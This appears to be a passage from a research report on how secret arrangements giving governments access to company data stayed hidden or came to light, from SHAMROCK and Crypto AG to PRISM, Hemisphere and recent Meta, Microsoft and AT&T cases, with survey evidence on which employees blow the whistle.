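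Prosecutors also charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, but he has not stood trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that he left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and resigned by email on the way. Senator Chuck Grassley later said that the Saudi operation had obtained information on more than 6,000 people. The managers who confronted Alzabarah had acted on a warning from Western intelligence officials, according to the *New York Times*. The newspaper broke the story in October 2018, almost four years after the bribery began. In December 2015, Twitter had warned a few dozen users that state-sponsored hackers might have targeted them, but it did not mention an employee or Saudi Arabia.

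Peiter Zatko then claimed that Twitter had more such employees. Zatko was a well-known hacker who had worked for the US Defense Department's research agency. He ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until it dismissed him in January 2022. He took his complaints to Congress and federal agencies, and CNN and the *Washington Post* reported them that August. Fung, in *Twitter is vulnerable to Russian and Chinese influence, whistleblower says*, describes a company that weak controls and poor judgment had exposed to several governments at once. Newslaundry (2022), an Indian media-news site, quotes the *Post*'s summary of the most serious claim, that India's government had forced Twitter to employ one of its agents, with access to user data, at a time of intense protests.

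On 13 September Zatko repeated the accusation under oath. PBS's *Twitter whistleblower raises privacy, security flaws before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2022) reported that he claimed Twitter had knowingly let India add agents who had access to highly sensitive data. His testimony, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2022), was more limited. He said he had high confidence that India had placed one person at Twitter, who was not an engineer, mainly to learn how the company's negotiations with the Indian government were going. That person worked alongside engineers, and Zatko testified that every engineer at Twitter could reach live user data.

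He named nobody and published no proof, but according to his complaint, the supporting material had gone to the Justice Department and the Senate Intelligence Committee. The *Post* found a second person who thought the employee was probably an agent. Twitter officials denied the claim to an Indian parliamentary committee, according to ThePrint, and it remains an allegation.

Zatko's claim about China was second-hand. About a week before his dismissal, he learned that the FBI had told Twitter's security staff of at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security on the payroll. In both the Saudi and the Chinese case, American or allied officials seem to have noticed the agent before anyone at Twitter did.

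Zatko testified that Twitter kept too few logs to show who had opened which accounts, and that his staff had to build a special system to watch one suspect. He also recalled telling an executive that he was confident the company employed a foreign agent. The executive replied that, since Twitter already had one, more would hardly matter, and that the office should keep growing. If Zatko's memory is accurate, managers do not always want to remove a spy, even when they had no part in the spying.

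Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and presented him as a disgruntled former employee, as Peterson reported in *Mudge's lawyer* (2022). The terms of a settlement may also help explain why he went to Congress and the regulators. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in June 2022 Twitter had agreed to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over his pay. The settlement barred him from speaking publicly about the company but left him free to complain to the government and testify to Congress.

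### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams had no such settlement to protect her when she published *Careless People*, a memoir of her years at Facebook, in March 2025. She was a director of public policy there until the company, now called Meta, dismissed her in 2017. In 2024 she filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. According to Wynn-Williams, the company spent years seeking permission to return. She says it built a censorship system that would have let a "chief editor" remove posts and shut the site down during unrest, and discussed giving Chinese officials access to the data of users in China. In April 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee under oath that executives had also been willing to expose Americans' data. Her main example was a planned undersea cable between the United States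 and China. She said Beijing had gained no access through it because Congress had stepped in, so on that point she, like the Google employees, was describing a risk.

Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality", but said that its interest in China had never been a secret and that it had dropped the ideas it explored. Other insiders support her on the censorship tool, which the *New York Times* reported in November 2016, citing current and former employees. But her claims about what executives were ready to give Chinese officials depend mainly on her own testimony and the internal documents she handed over.

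Meta took immediate action against Wynn-Williams, who had signed a severance agreement in 2017 that forbade her to disparage the company. The day after the book went on sale, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller even though she could not discuss it. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for every breach. Meta has said that the penalty was a term of the agreement she signed.

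In April 2025, Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Meta about its reported efforts to silence Wynn-Williams. On 22 July 2026, Grassley (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and three other executives that the company had still not fully answered. By then Wynn-Williams had sued Meta in federal court. According to her complaint, the company sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales, where she sat on a panel but did not speak.

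Grassley's letter also concerned two Meta researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had anonymously given the committee documents about child safety. Their disclosure did not involve government access, but what happened to them would worry any Meta employee planning to reveal such access. Meta dismissed both in 2026. Their lawyers allege that this was retaliation, and that Meta could identify them from records of who had opened which files and from watermarks containing a code for the employee who accessed each document. DeFriez's managers told him that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August.

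### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The system went into use in 2022, after a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the newspaper equated to about 200 million hours of audio.

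The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people, some from the company and some from Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft's staff could see how much storage the customer was using and what engineers had discussed with it, but the recordings were the customer's private files. The unit's own members were therefore best placed to describe the calls and what the unit did with them.

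Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees protested, and in May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It told the *Guardian* that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. It then hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and artificial intelligence services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had used Microsoft's own business records, without opening the customer's files, and had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the storage in the Netherlands. He also thanked the newspaper, noting that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get itself.

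The remedy was incomplete. The *Guardian*'s intelligence sources said Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and dismissed several employees who had protested openly, some for occupying Smith's office in August, a month before he announced the change.

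### The British demand to Apple

Britain's secret notice to Apple became public faster than any other arrangement in this group. The Home Office served it in January 2025, and Joseph Menn, who had broken the Yahoo story, reported it in the *Washington Post* on 7 February. The notice required Apple to be able to retrieve data that customers anywhere in the world had stored with its strongest encryption.

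It is quite possible that no Apple employee leaked the British notice. The *Post* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and described one person it consulted as an adviser to the United States on encryption. It also reported that Biden administration officials had been following the dispute since Britain first warned Apple of a possible demand. American officials therefore had the knowledge to leak the notice, and British law could do little to them. They also had a motive, because the notice threatened Americans' data too. Apple's lawyers and executives had a motive as well, but they would have broken a statutory duty of silence by talking. The published evidence does not show who talked.

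Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users, but its dispute with the government continued before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April the judges refused and disclosed only that Apple had brought a claim about the minister's power to issue such notices. Neither side would confirm the press reports.

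The disclosure had more effect in Washington. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she had learned of the demand from the press, and American officials raised it with the British government. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. If both reports are right, publicity ended the demand for foreign users' data but left Apple's British customers in much the same position as before.

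### Google, Amazon and the Nimbus contract

Nimbus differs from the other cases because the contract was never secret. Israel announced in 2021 that Google and Amazon would supply its government, including the military, with cloud computing worth about $1.2 billion. Employees of both companies objected publicly that October, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices.

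In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call published some of the contract's secret terms. Israel feared that a foreign court might order the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbid them to say so. The contract therefore required them to signal any such handover by sending Israel a small payment based on the country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). The companies denied that they would evade their legal obligations, and the reports did not establish that either had ever sent such a payment. The documents came from Israel's finance ministry, which again suggests that the source was an official and not an employee of either company.

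### Routes and delays

Each delay in the table runs from the first work on an arrangement to the first substantial report. Where the planning date is vague, the delay runs from the arrangement's first use.

| Arrangement | Route to the public | Delay | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and China (Dragonfly) | Leaked documents, then unnamed and named staff | About 19 months | Project admitted, launch plans disputed |
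| Twitter and Saudi Arabia | Press report, then prosecution | Almost 4 years | Proved against one employee, alleged against another |
| Twitter, India and China | Disclosure to US authorities, sworn testimony | Unknown | Alleged |
| Facebook and China | Unnamed staff in 2016, memoir and sworn testimony in 2025 | Up to 2 years for the censorship tool, about 10 for the rest | Attempt to enter China admitted, offers of data alleged |
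| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Leaked documents, company and military sources | About 3 years | Partly confirmed by Microsoft |
| Apple and Britain | Unnamed sources, perhaps officials | Weeks | Legal challenge confirmed, text of the notice secret |
| Google, Amazon and Israel (Nimbus terms) | Leaked government documents | Over 4 years | Contract public, signalling scheme disputed |

Leaked documents did the most to change companies' behavior. Google and Microsoft both declined to comment or said they didn't know at first, but changed course within months because their own staff could check the leaked material against internal records. Zatko and Wynn-Williams made sworn claims under their own names, risking prosecution if they lied. No court or regulator has publicly ruled on what either said about foreign governments. Zatko's evidence stayed with the authorities, and the project Wynn-Williams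 described had ended years earlier, so Meta could not respond by canceling it.

The quickest disclosure concerned a demand that Apple opposed. Apple had told Parliament in 2024 that Britain should not decide what encryption the rest of the world could use, and its allies in the American government agreed. At AT&T and Google, management wanted the arrangement, and it stayed secret until someone lower in the company revealed it.

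Google and Microsoft were also free to end their involvement. No law required Google to build a search engine for China, and Microsoft could enforce its own terms of service against a customer. A company under a binding order at home does not have that freedom. Apple was under such an order and could only withdraw the feature and go to court.

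## Which secret arrangements stayed hidden for years, and how?

Several arrangements between companies and governments lasted for years or decades before the public had proof of them, and the proof usually came from government files or government staff. Company employees noticed some of these arrangements, and a few spoke about them, but they could rarely prove what they suspected. The known cases probably understate how long such secrets can last, because they exclude arrangements that are still secret.

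### SHAMROCK and the telegraph companies

During the Second World War, American military censors screened every international telegram and passed useful foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep receiving them after the war, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the three companies that carried most of the traffic. The resulting programme, SHAMROCK, ran until 15 May 1975. The Church Committee, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies, published the fullest account in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976). It thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. The NSA, which took over the programme in 1952, estimated that its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month by the time it ended.

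ITT at first "very definitely and finally refused" to take part. A vice-president of Western Union agreed, as long as the Attorney General did not rule the interception illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed the same day, on much the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was also willing. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to divulge its contents, and the committee found no evidence that the Attorney General had approved the plan before the companies began handing over messages that autumn.

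Executives at Western Union and RCA worried that their own staff would expose the arrangement, so they told almost nobody. The telegraph workers' union had often reported minor breaches of the communications rules, and the Army's representatives wrote that the executives feared "severe repercussions" if the union disclosed something this large. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that "only two or three individuals" at each company knew, though he probably left out the workers who handed over the telegrams. An RCA executive rejected a plan for employees to sort the messages because he did not want them involved, so the Army sent its own people to do it on RCA's premises. At Western Union, employees ran the microfilm machine themselves, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. According to the Church Committee's chairman, who made the programme public, the companies had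 also decided at the outset to keep no documents.

The companies kept asking for protection from prosecution. In December 1947 the Defense Secretary, James Forrestal, promised it to ITT and RCA on the president's behalf, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his department quietly asked Congress to relax the 1934 act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in closed session, but not unanimously, and the department dropped the proposal to avoid an open debate on the Senate floor. The companies received their last known assurance in 1949.

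After that, the arrangement took little effort to keep secret, because mid-level managers inherited it, assumed it was valid and carried on. In the 1960s, RCA and ITT began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search them by computer and pick out those of Americans on a watch list, including opponents of the Vietnam War. The companies believed the agency wanted only foreign messages, and none of them asked whether this was true. By then, perhaps nobody at the companies knew both about the access and what the NSA was using it for.

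Some executives found out by accident, but none of them told the public. One at Western Union International, which had taken over the overseas business, recalled finding the microfilm machine on the transmission floor in about 1965. He said that he demanded a written request and that the NSA removed the machine instead. The agency's documents contradict him, showing that a different vice-president found it in February 1968 and told the company's president, whose staff then questioned the courier. The courier said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The copying continued until 1972, when company officials discovered it again and stopped it.

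The Senate committee learned of the programme from the government's own records. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, had ordered its staff to report any past abuses they knew of. The committee received the compiled reports in May 1975, and they mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The committee's lawyer, L. Britt Snider, describes the investigation in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, an article for a CIA journal. Before receiving the reports, he and a colleague had interviewed several retired NSA employees, whose worst complaints concerned parking spaces and false timesheets. The NSA put off his questions for weeks and agreed to brief him only after a story appeared in the *New York Times*. Snider thinks the leak came from the committee, most likely from its staff. Louis Tordella, the NSA's recently retired deputy director, then told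 him most of the story at home.

Church read the findings into the record on 6 November 1975, over President Ford's objections, and named the companies. Schlesinger, by then Defense Secretary, had ended the programme that May. The NSA said the programme no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown. Much of the evidence about the union and the lawyers surfaced around March 1976, when a lower-level NSA employee showed his superiors a file containing it.

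### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it from its founder, Boris Hagelin, for about $5.75 million. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Its owners rigged many of the machines so that the output looked random but repeated at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the *Post*'s article.

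The secret relationship was older than the purchase. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company launched a model whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. When the agencies set up a new board, only one member, Sture Nyberg, knew about the CIA. His successors as chief executive and a few technical staff also knew. The *Post*'s account and Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two Dutch specialists who advised on the investigation, together identify about ten insiders by name or code name, though the true total is probably higher. The company had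 more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s. According to Swissinfo's *Former Swiss defence minister denies knowledge of Crypto-CIA links*, CIA documents also name Georg Stucky, a board member from 1992 to 2016, who says he does not recall being told.

Keeping the secret was hard on some of those who knew it. The agencies brought in a Siemens engineer to run research, and according to Crypto Museum, he could not handle the secrecy, began drinking heavily and lost his job after a traffic accident.

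The engineers who didn't know about the rigging posed a different problem because they kept fixing the weaknesses. After Peter Frutiger, the head of research, fixed the Syrian army's machines, the NSA could no longer read their messages. Jürg Spörndli found he could break one model by comparing 100 characters of a coded message with the original text. Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials had thought "too bright to remain unwitting", designed a code so strong that the company had built 50 machines with it before managers noticed. The company sold those 50 to banks and put the rigged version in the rest. Managers told the engineers that the inferior designs came from Siemens. When that explanation became less convincing, the chief executive told a few of them that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to confirm that the German government was limiting the company's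 technology, and it seemed to quiet them.

In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. Few engineers felt able to argue with him. His designs had to pass the usual statistical tests, and any flaw someone found had to look like a programming or human error.

Frutiger left in March 1977. According to the CIA's internal history, the chief executive fired him for repairing the Syrian machines, and the CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet. In 2020 Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper that he had known everything, had cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and had resigned because his conscience troubled him. He may have embellished his account over time, but if it is true, an insider with full knowledge left on principle and then said nothing in public for 17 years.

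The first serious public accusations followed an arrest. In 1992 Iran, which suspected its Crypto machines were rigged, detained Hans Buehler, a company salesman who knew nothing about the rigging. The company secured his release after nine months by paying $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Buehler came home convinced that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, and he told Swiss reporters so. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report that also featured Frutiger with his identity hidden. The company's chief executive went on air to deny accusations he knew were true, and the CIA's historian later judged that his performance might have saved the operation. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that NSA officials had visited Zug in the 1970s as consultants from a front company. They had given their real names, which a Crypto employee recorded in meeting notes.

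The accusations against Crypto AG were correct, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon began buying again. The Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned the company. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary of a parliamentary inquiry, explains that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had found out in the autumn of 1993 who owned it and was using weaknesses in its devices to read foreign messages. Only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew. They did not tell the politicians responsible for the police, and no defence minister learned the truth until August 2019.

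The proof that emerged in 2020 was a 96-page internal history the CIA wrote in 2004 and an oral history by German intelligence officials. The reporters did not identify their source. The Swiss inquiry noted that the Americans seem to have given the Germans a copy of the CIA's history in about 2005, and that this version reached the press. It therefore probably leaked from the German side. The documents confirmed suspicions that former employees had held for decades. Caflisch, who left in 1995, said she now wondered whether she should have left earlier.

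### PRISM and Edward Snowden

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides from an NSA presentation about PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine internet services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple. According to the slides, Microsoft's participation began in September 2007 and Apple's in October 2012, so the programme had been secret for almost six years. A day earlier the *Guardian* had published a secret court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records in bulk. Edward Snowden, who worked for the NSA contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, had copied a large number of the agency's documents and supplied both the slides and the order. He revealed his name on 9 June, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act that month.

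An engineer at Google or Apple could at most have known about that company's own dealings with the government, while Snowden had access to a set of NSA training slides that described all nine companies.

The companies denied taking part in PRISM. "We have never heard of PRISM," Apple said. According to HuffPost's *PRISM Spying Denials From Tech Companies Baffle Security Experts*, Mark Zuckerberg called the press reports outrageous and wrote that Facebook had never given any government direct access to its servers. The day after the story broke, Suderman (2013) noted in *Why Are Big Tech Companies Denying Involvement* that Google, Facebook and Yahoo had all used the phrase "direct access". He suggested that the statements might be technically accurate because the data passed through an intermediary, or that very few people at each company knew.

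A company spokesman who said that he had never heard of PRISM, and that the government could not browse the company's servers, was probably right on both counts. In March 2014 the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, told the government's privacy oversight board that PRISM was an internal government name, and that the companies had known about the collection because they received legal orders for it. The NSA sent a company an email address or other identifier, and the company supplied the matching messages. The denials still misled the public, because the companies were secretly giving the NSA their customers' messages, and most readers wanted to know whether that was happening.

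In June 2013 the *New York Times* reported that company employees who handled these orders could not discuss the details even with colleagues, and that some had security clearances. An engineer who built the system for sending the data might have thought it was only a tool for answering legal demands, since the companies also receive thousands of these from ordinary police. No one has published a count of how many employees understood more. A plausible upper estimate is a few dozen at each of the larger companies, and a small company like PalTalk may have had two or three.

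Even a well-informed lawyer at one of the companies would have had little to reveal. Anyone could already read in Section 702 that the government could direct companies to help it. People were surprised in 2013 by the list of companies and the scale of the collection, and no single company's employees could have disclosed the whole list.

### Hemisphere and AT&T's work for immigration enforcement

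Under the Hemisphere program, the government paid AT&T from 2007 to place AT&T employees in drug-enforcement units in three states, where they searched the company's call records for federal and local investigators. The records went back to 1987 and covered calls that passed through AT&T's switches even when the caller used another phone company. Investigators needed only an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval.

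Many more people knew about Hemisphere than about SHAMROCK. They included AT&T staff, detectives, federal agents and the officials who paid for the service, probably hundreds of people in all. Training slides included an instruction never to mention Hemisphere in any official document. If a search produced something useful, investigators were to obtain the same records again with an ordinary subpoena and cite those instead, so that defendants and judges would not learn of the first search.

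One set of the slides became public anyway. Drew Hendricks, a peace activist in Washington state, sent public-records requests to West Coast police agencies and received the slides among the records. He gave them to the *New York Times*, which published the story in September 2013, when Hemisphere had been running for about six years. No AT&T employee is known to have spoken out, although those stationed in the drug units knew the work best. They may have kept quiet simply because they regarded it as lawful police work, which they could have done even without secrecy rules.

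Federal funding for Hemisphere ended in September 2024. In November 2026, *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was buying what appeared to be a similar service. An internal ICE document described it as access to "AT&T's raw data and experienced analysts".

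ICE awarded the agreement to AT&T in September 2025 without competition, for up to five years and $11.3 million, according to the contract record, HigherGov's *70CMSD25C00000005* (2025). The record was publicly available online, but it described the service as data analytics for investigations into organised crime and did not mention telephone calls. The arrangement was partly public for 14 months before a reporter explained what it probably involved.

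The document again appears to have come from a public-records request. Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that 404 Media obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. The summary also reports that the list of investigations the service supports was blacked out, which is consistent with an agency redacting the document before release. Nothing published suggests that an AT&T employee was involved. Cox's article asked for further sources, but it addressed people working at ICE and other federal agencies.

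Bot Mutiny also reports that AT&T's Data Analytical Services used to be called Hemisphere, according to a document that Senator Wyden's office had previously obtained. Wyden called the ICE contract a "zombie version" of Hemisphere. AT&T replied that the law requires it to provide information when the government makes a lawful demand. That explains why it hands over records, but not why it sells its analysts' services. ICE did not respond.

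### The payment to RSA

RSA, an American security company, sold a toolkit that other firms used to build encryption into their products. Encryption depends on random numbers, and in 2004 RSA made Dual EC the toolkit's default random number generator. Dual EC works from two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knows the secret number linking the points can work out the generator's internal state from a short stretch of its output and predict everything it will produce next. The NSA had supplied the points, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose them might know the secret number.

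RSA kept the generator as its default until September 2013, when press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. That December, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make the generator its default. He cited two people familiar with the contract and also interviewed a dozen current and former employees. One of the employees said that business executives had handled the deal when the company's research group had lost most of its influence. RSA denied that it had intended to weaken its products. The generator's weakness had been public for six years by then, but outsiders could not see that anyone had paid RSA to use the generator.

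### How compartmentalisation works

A company can leave secret work to a few cleared staff, who can be prosecuted if they talk. The NSA also limited how many of its own people knew about SHAMROCK. According to the Church Committee, responsibility rested with the director, his deputy and one lower-level manager, and only two people held that last job in 23 years. The couriers who carried the tapes did not know what the agency looked for in them. The weakness of this method is that other employees can see they are being kept out. At AT&T, the locked door of Room 641A was one of the first things that made Mark Klein suspicious.

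Cover stories give people who notice something an innocent explanation. RCA's employees in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. To give the NSA a place in New York to copy the magnetic tapes, the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan from 1966 to 1973, posing as a television tape processing company. A cover story has to convince the most knowledgeable person who hears it, which is why Siemens was a poor one for Crypto's cryptographers. It worked better on the sales staff, who could not test the machines.

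Managers can also separate the team doing the work from the teams most likely to object. If Reuters' sources are right, RSA's executives made their deal without involving the mathematicians. Yahoo left out its security team, and Google kept its privacy staff away from Dragonfly's critical meetings. But employees who don't know about an arrangement can disrupt it by accident. Crypto's engineers fixed the weaknesses because they thought that was their job, and Yahoo's security team mistook the email scanner for an attack. Managers at both companies then had to choose between letting the access fail and telling more people.

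Employees are least able to expose secret data collection when it happens where none of them can see it. In October 2013, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's, outside the companies' buildings. In one 30-day period, the agencies sent more than 180 million records back to the NSA's headquarters. The report disproved what Ali Golshan, a former intelligence analyst, had told HuffPost that June, which was that the NSA could not possibly collect data from technology companies without their knowledge. Google's engineers were furious when they learned of the tapping, and the company hurried to encrypt the links. The engineers would very likely have exposed the tapping had they known about it, since neither they nor their managers had agreed to it.

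The table gives the time between the start of each arrangement and the first public proof of it. The counts cover people at the companies unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Years hidden | People in the know | Route of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 30 (1945–1975) | Two or three per company in 1946, by the Army's account, plus those who handed over telegrams | CIA's internal list of abuses, Senate inquiry, press leak |
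| Crypto AG | 50 under the agencies' ownership (1970–2020), 69 from the first agreement | About ten identified over the whole period, probably more (estimate) | Staff accounts in 1994 and 1995, then leaked CIA and German histories |
| PRISM | Almost 6 (2007–2013) | From two or three to a few dozen per company (estimate) | NSA contractor |
| Tapped links at Google and Yahoo | Unknown | Probably none | NSA contractor |
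| Hemisphere | About 6 (2007–2013) | Hundreds, mostly police and officials (estimate) | Public-records requests |
| AT&T and ICE | 14 months (2025–2026), though the contract itself was public | About 14 full-time staff (HigherGov's estimate) | Freedom-of-information request, according to Bot Mutiny |
| RSA | About 9 (2004–2013) | A few executives (estimate) | Snowden's documents, then unnamed sources |

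## Who comes forward, and under what conditions?

Only a few of the people who could have exposed secret government access did so. Insiders who know of it are too few and too hard to find for researchers to survey, so most evidence on whether people come forward is from other kinds of cases, such as accounting fraud, dangerous products and government waste.

### Whistleblowers who became known

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists of notable cases, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, the group that sent Babak Pasdar's affidavit to Congress. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motive. The cases run from 1978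 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Six of the 30 come from intelligence, more than from any other industry, including three from the NSA.

Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. For example, 13 of the 30 whistleblowers had feared retaliation, five had not, and the sources were unclear about the other 12, so the share who had feared it lies between 43% and 83%.

The typical whistleblower in the sample had a lot to lose. The average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and at least 90% were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, and between 20% and 33% had taken part in it.

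At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker checked their accounts against other people's and left the motive blank when they were unsure. Even with these checks, the share with moral motives is surprisingly high.

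At least 67% of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, but at least 83% of the last reports went outside. This suggests that many people try their own organisation first and go outside when that fails. At least 77% reported while they still worked there. The insiders who exposed American surveillance took longer and left their jobs before they spoke.

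Most of the wrongdoing was continuous. In the 19 such cases with a known end, it lasted a median of 3 years. The average was higher, about 7 years, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. Those two are closer in length to SHAMROCK and Crypto AG than the typical case is.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least 13% received death threats. Disclosure harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped the careers of a few. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but the army analyst Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor Reality Winner later lost it.

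The main weakness of the sample is that it contains only people who spoke and were heard. If 87% of the colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and stayed silent also had moral objections, that motive would not explain who speaks. Similarly, we cannot infer how many witnesses never report from the finding that most whistleblowers report within a year. Beri and Baker acknowledge this weakness. They collected what they could about silent colleagues, but it was too little to publish. Their lists also favour famous cases, and a case is less likely to become famous if its source is unknown.

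In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) avoided the bias towards famous whistleblowers by starting with the frauds and tracing who exposed them. They read roughly 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, all of which had led to shareholder lawsuits. Employees brought 17% of the frauds to light, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, since some could have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst.

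The whistleblower was not named in 45% of the employee cases, while 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. The gap is probably due to choosing famous cases. Of the named employees, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or lost much of their former role. Many told reporters some version of "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

Money made a large difference. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Under American law, people who reveal fraud against the government receive a share of the money it recovers, and healthcare companies get much of their income from the government. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million. But this study, too, covers only frauds that somebody exposed.

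### Employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet

Surveys of ordinary employees include the people who never told anyone. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports a survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals over their treatment at work. The board sent questionnaires to 71,970 federal employees in 2010, and 58% answered. About 11% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. Of these witnesses, 35% did not report it and 33% told their immediate supervisor. Only 1.8% told anyone in Congress, and 0.6% told the news media.

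Federal employees used to stay silent more often. In 1992 the same board found that 40% of witnesses had reported nothing, and the GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites a 1983 survey in which the figure was 69%. Reporting rates elsewhere vary widely. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites surveys in which 26% of witnesses reported wrongdoing at a military base and 39% did so in the Australian public sector.

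The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association for corporate ethics staff, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries for its *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report*. In the median country, 72% of those who had seen misconduct reported it, and 46% of those who reported it thought they had suffered for it. Reporting rates ranged from 49% in Japan to 90% in India. In the United States the rate fell from 75% in 2017 to 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2023 (ECI, 2025). These figures cover 26 kinds of misconduct, many of them presumably much safer to report than a secret government programme.

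In the surveys, most employees who see something wrong tell somebody, usually a manager or a colleague, but hardly any tell the public. Reporting secret government access only inside the company leaves the public unaware of it.

People also overestimate how likely they are to report misconduct. More than 85% of employees say they would, but fewer than half do so when they see it, according to *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* by Ethisphere, a company that sells ethics assessments. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), which pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people, found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did.

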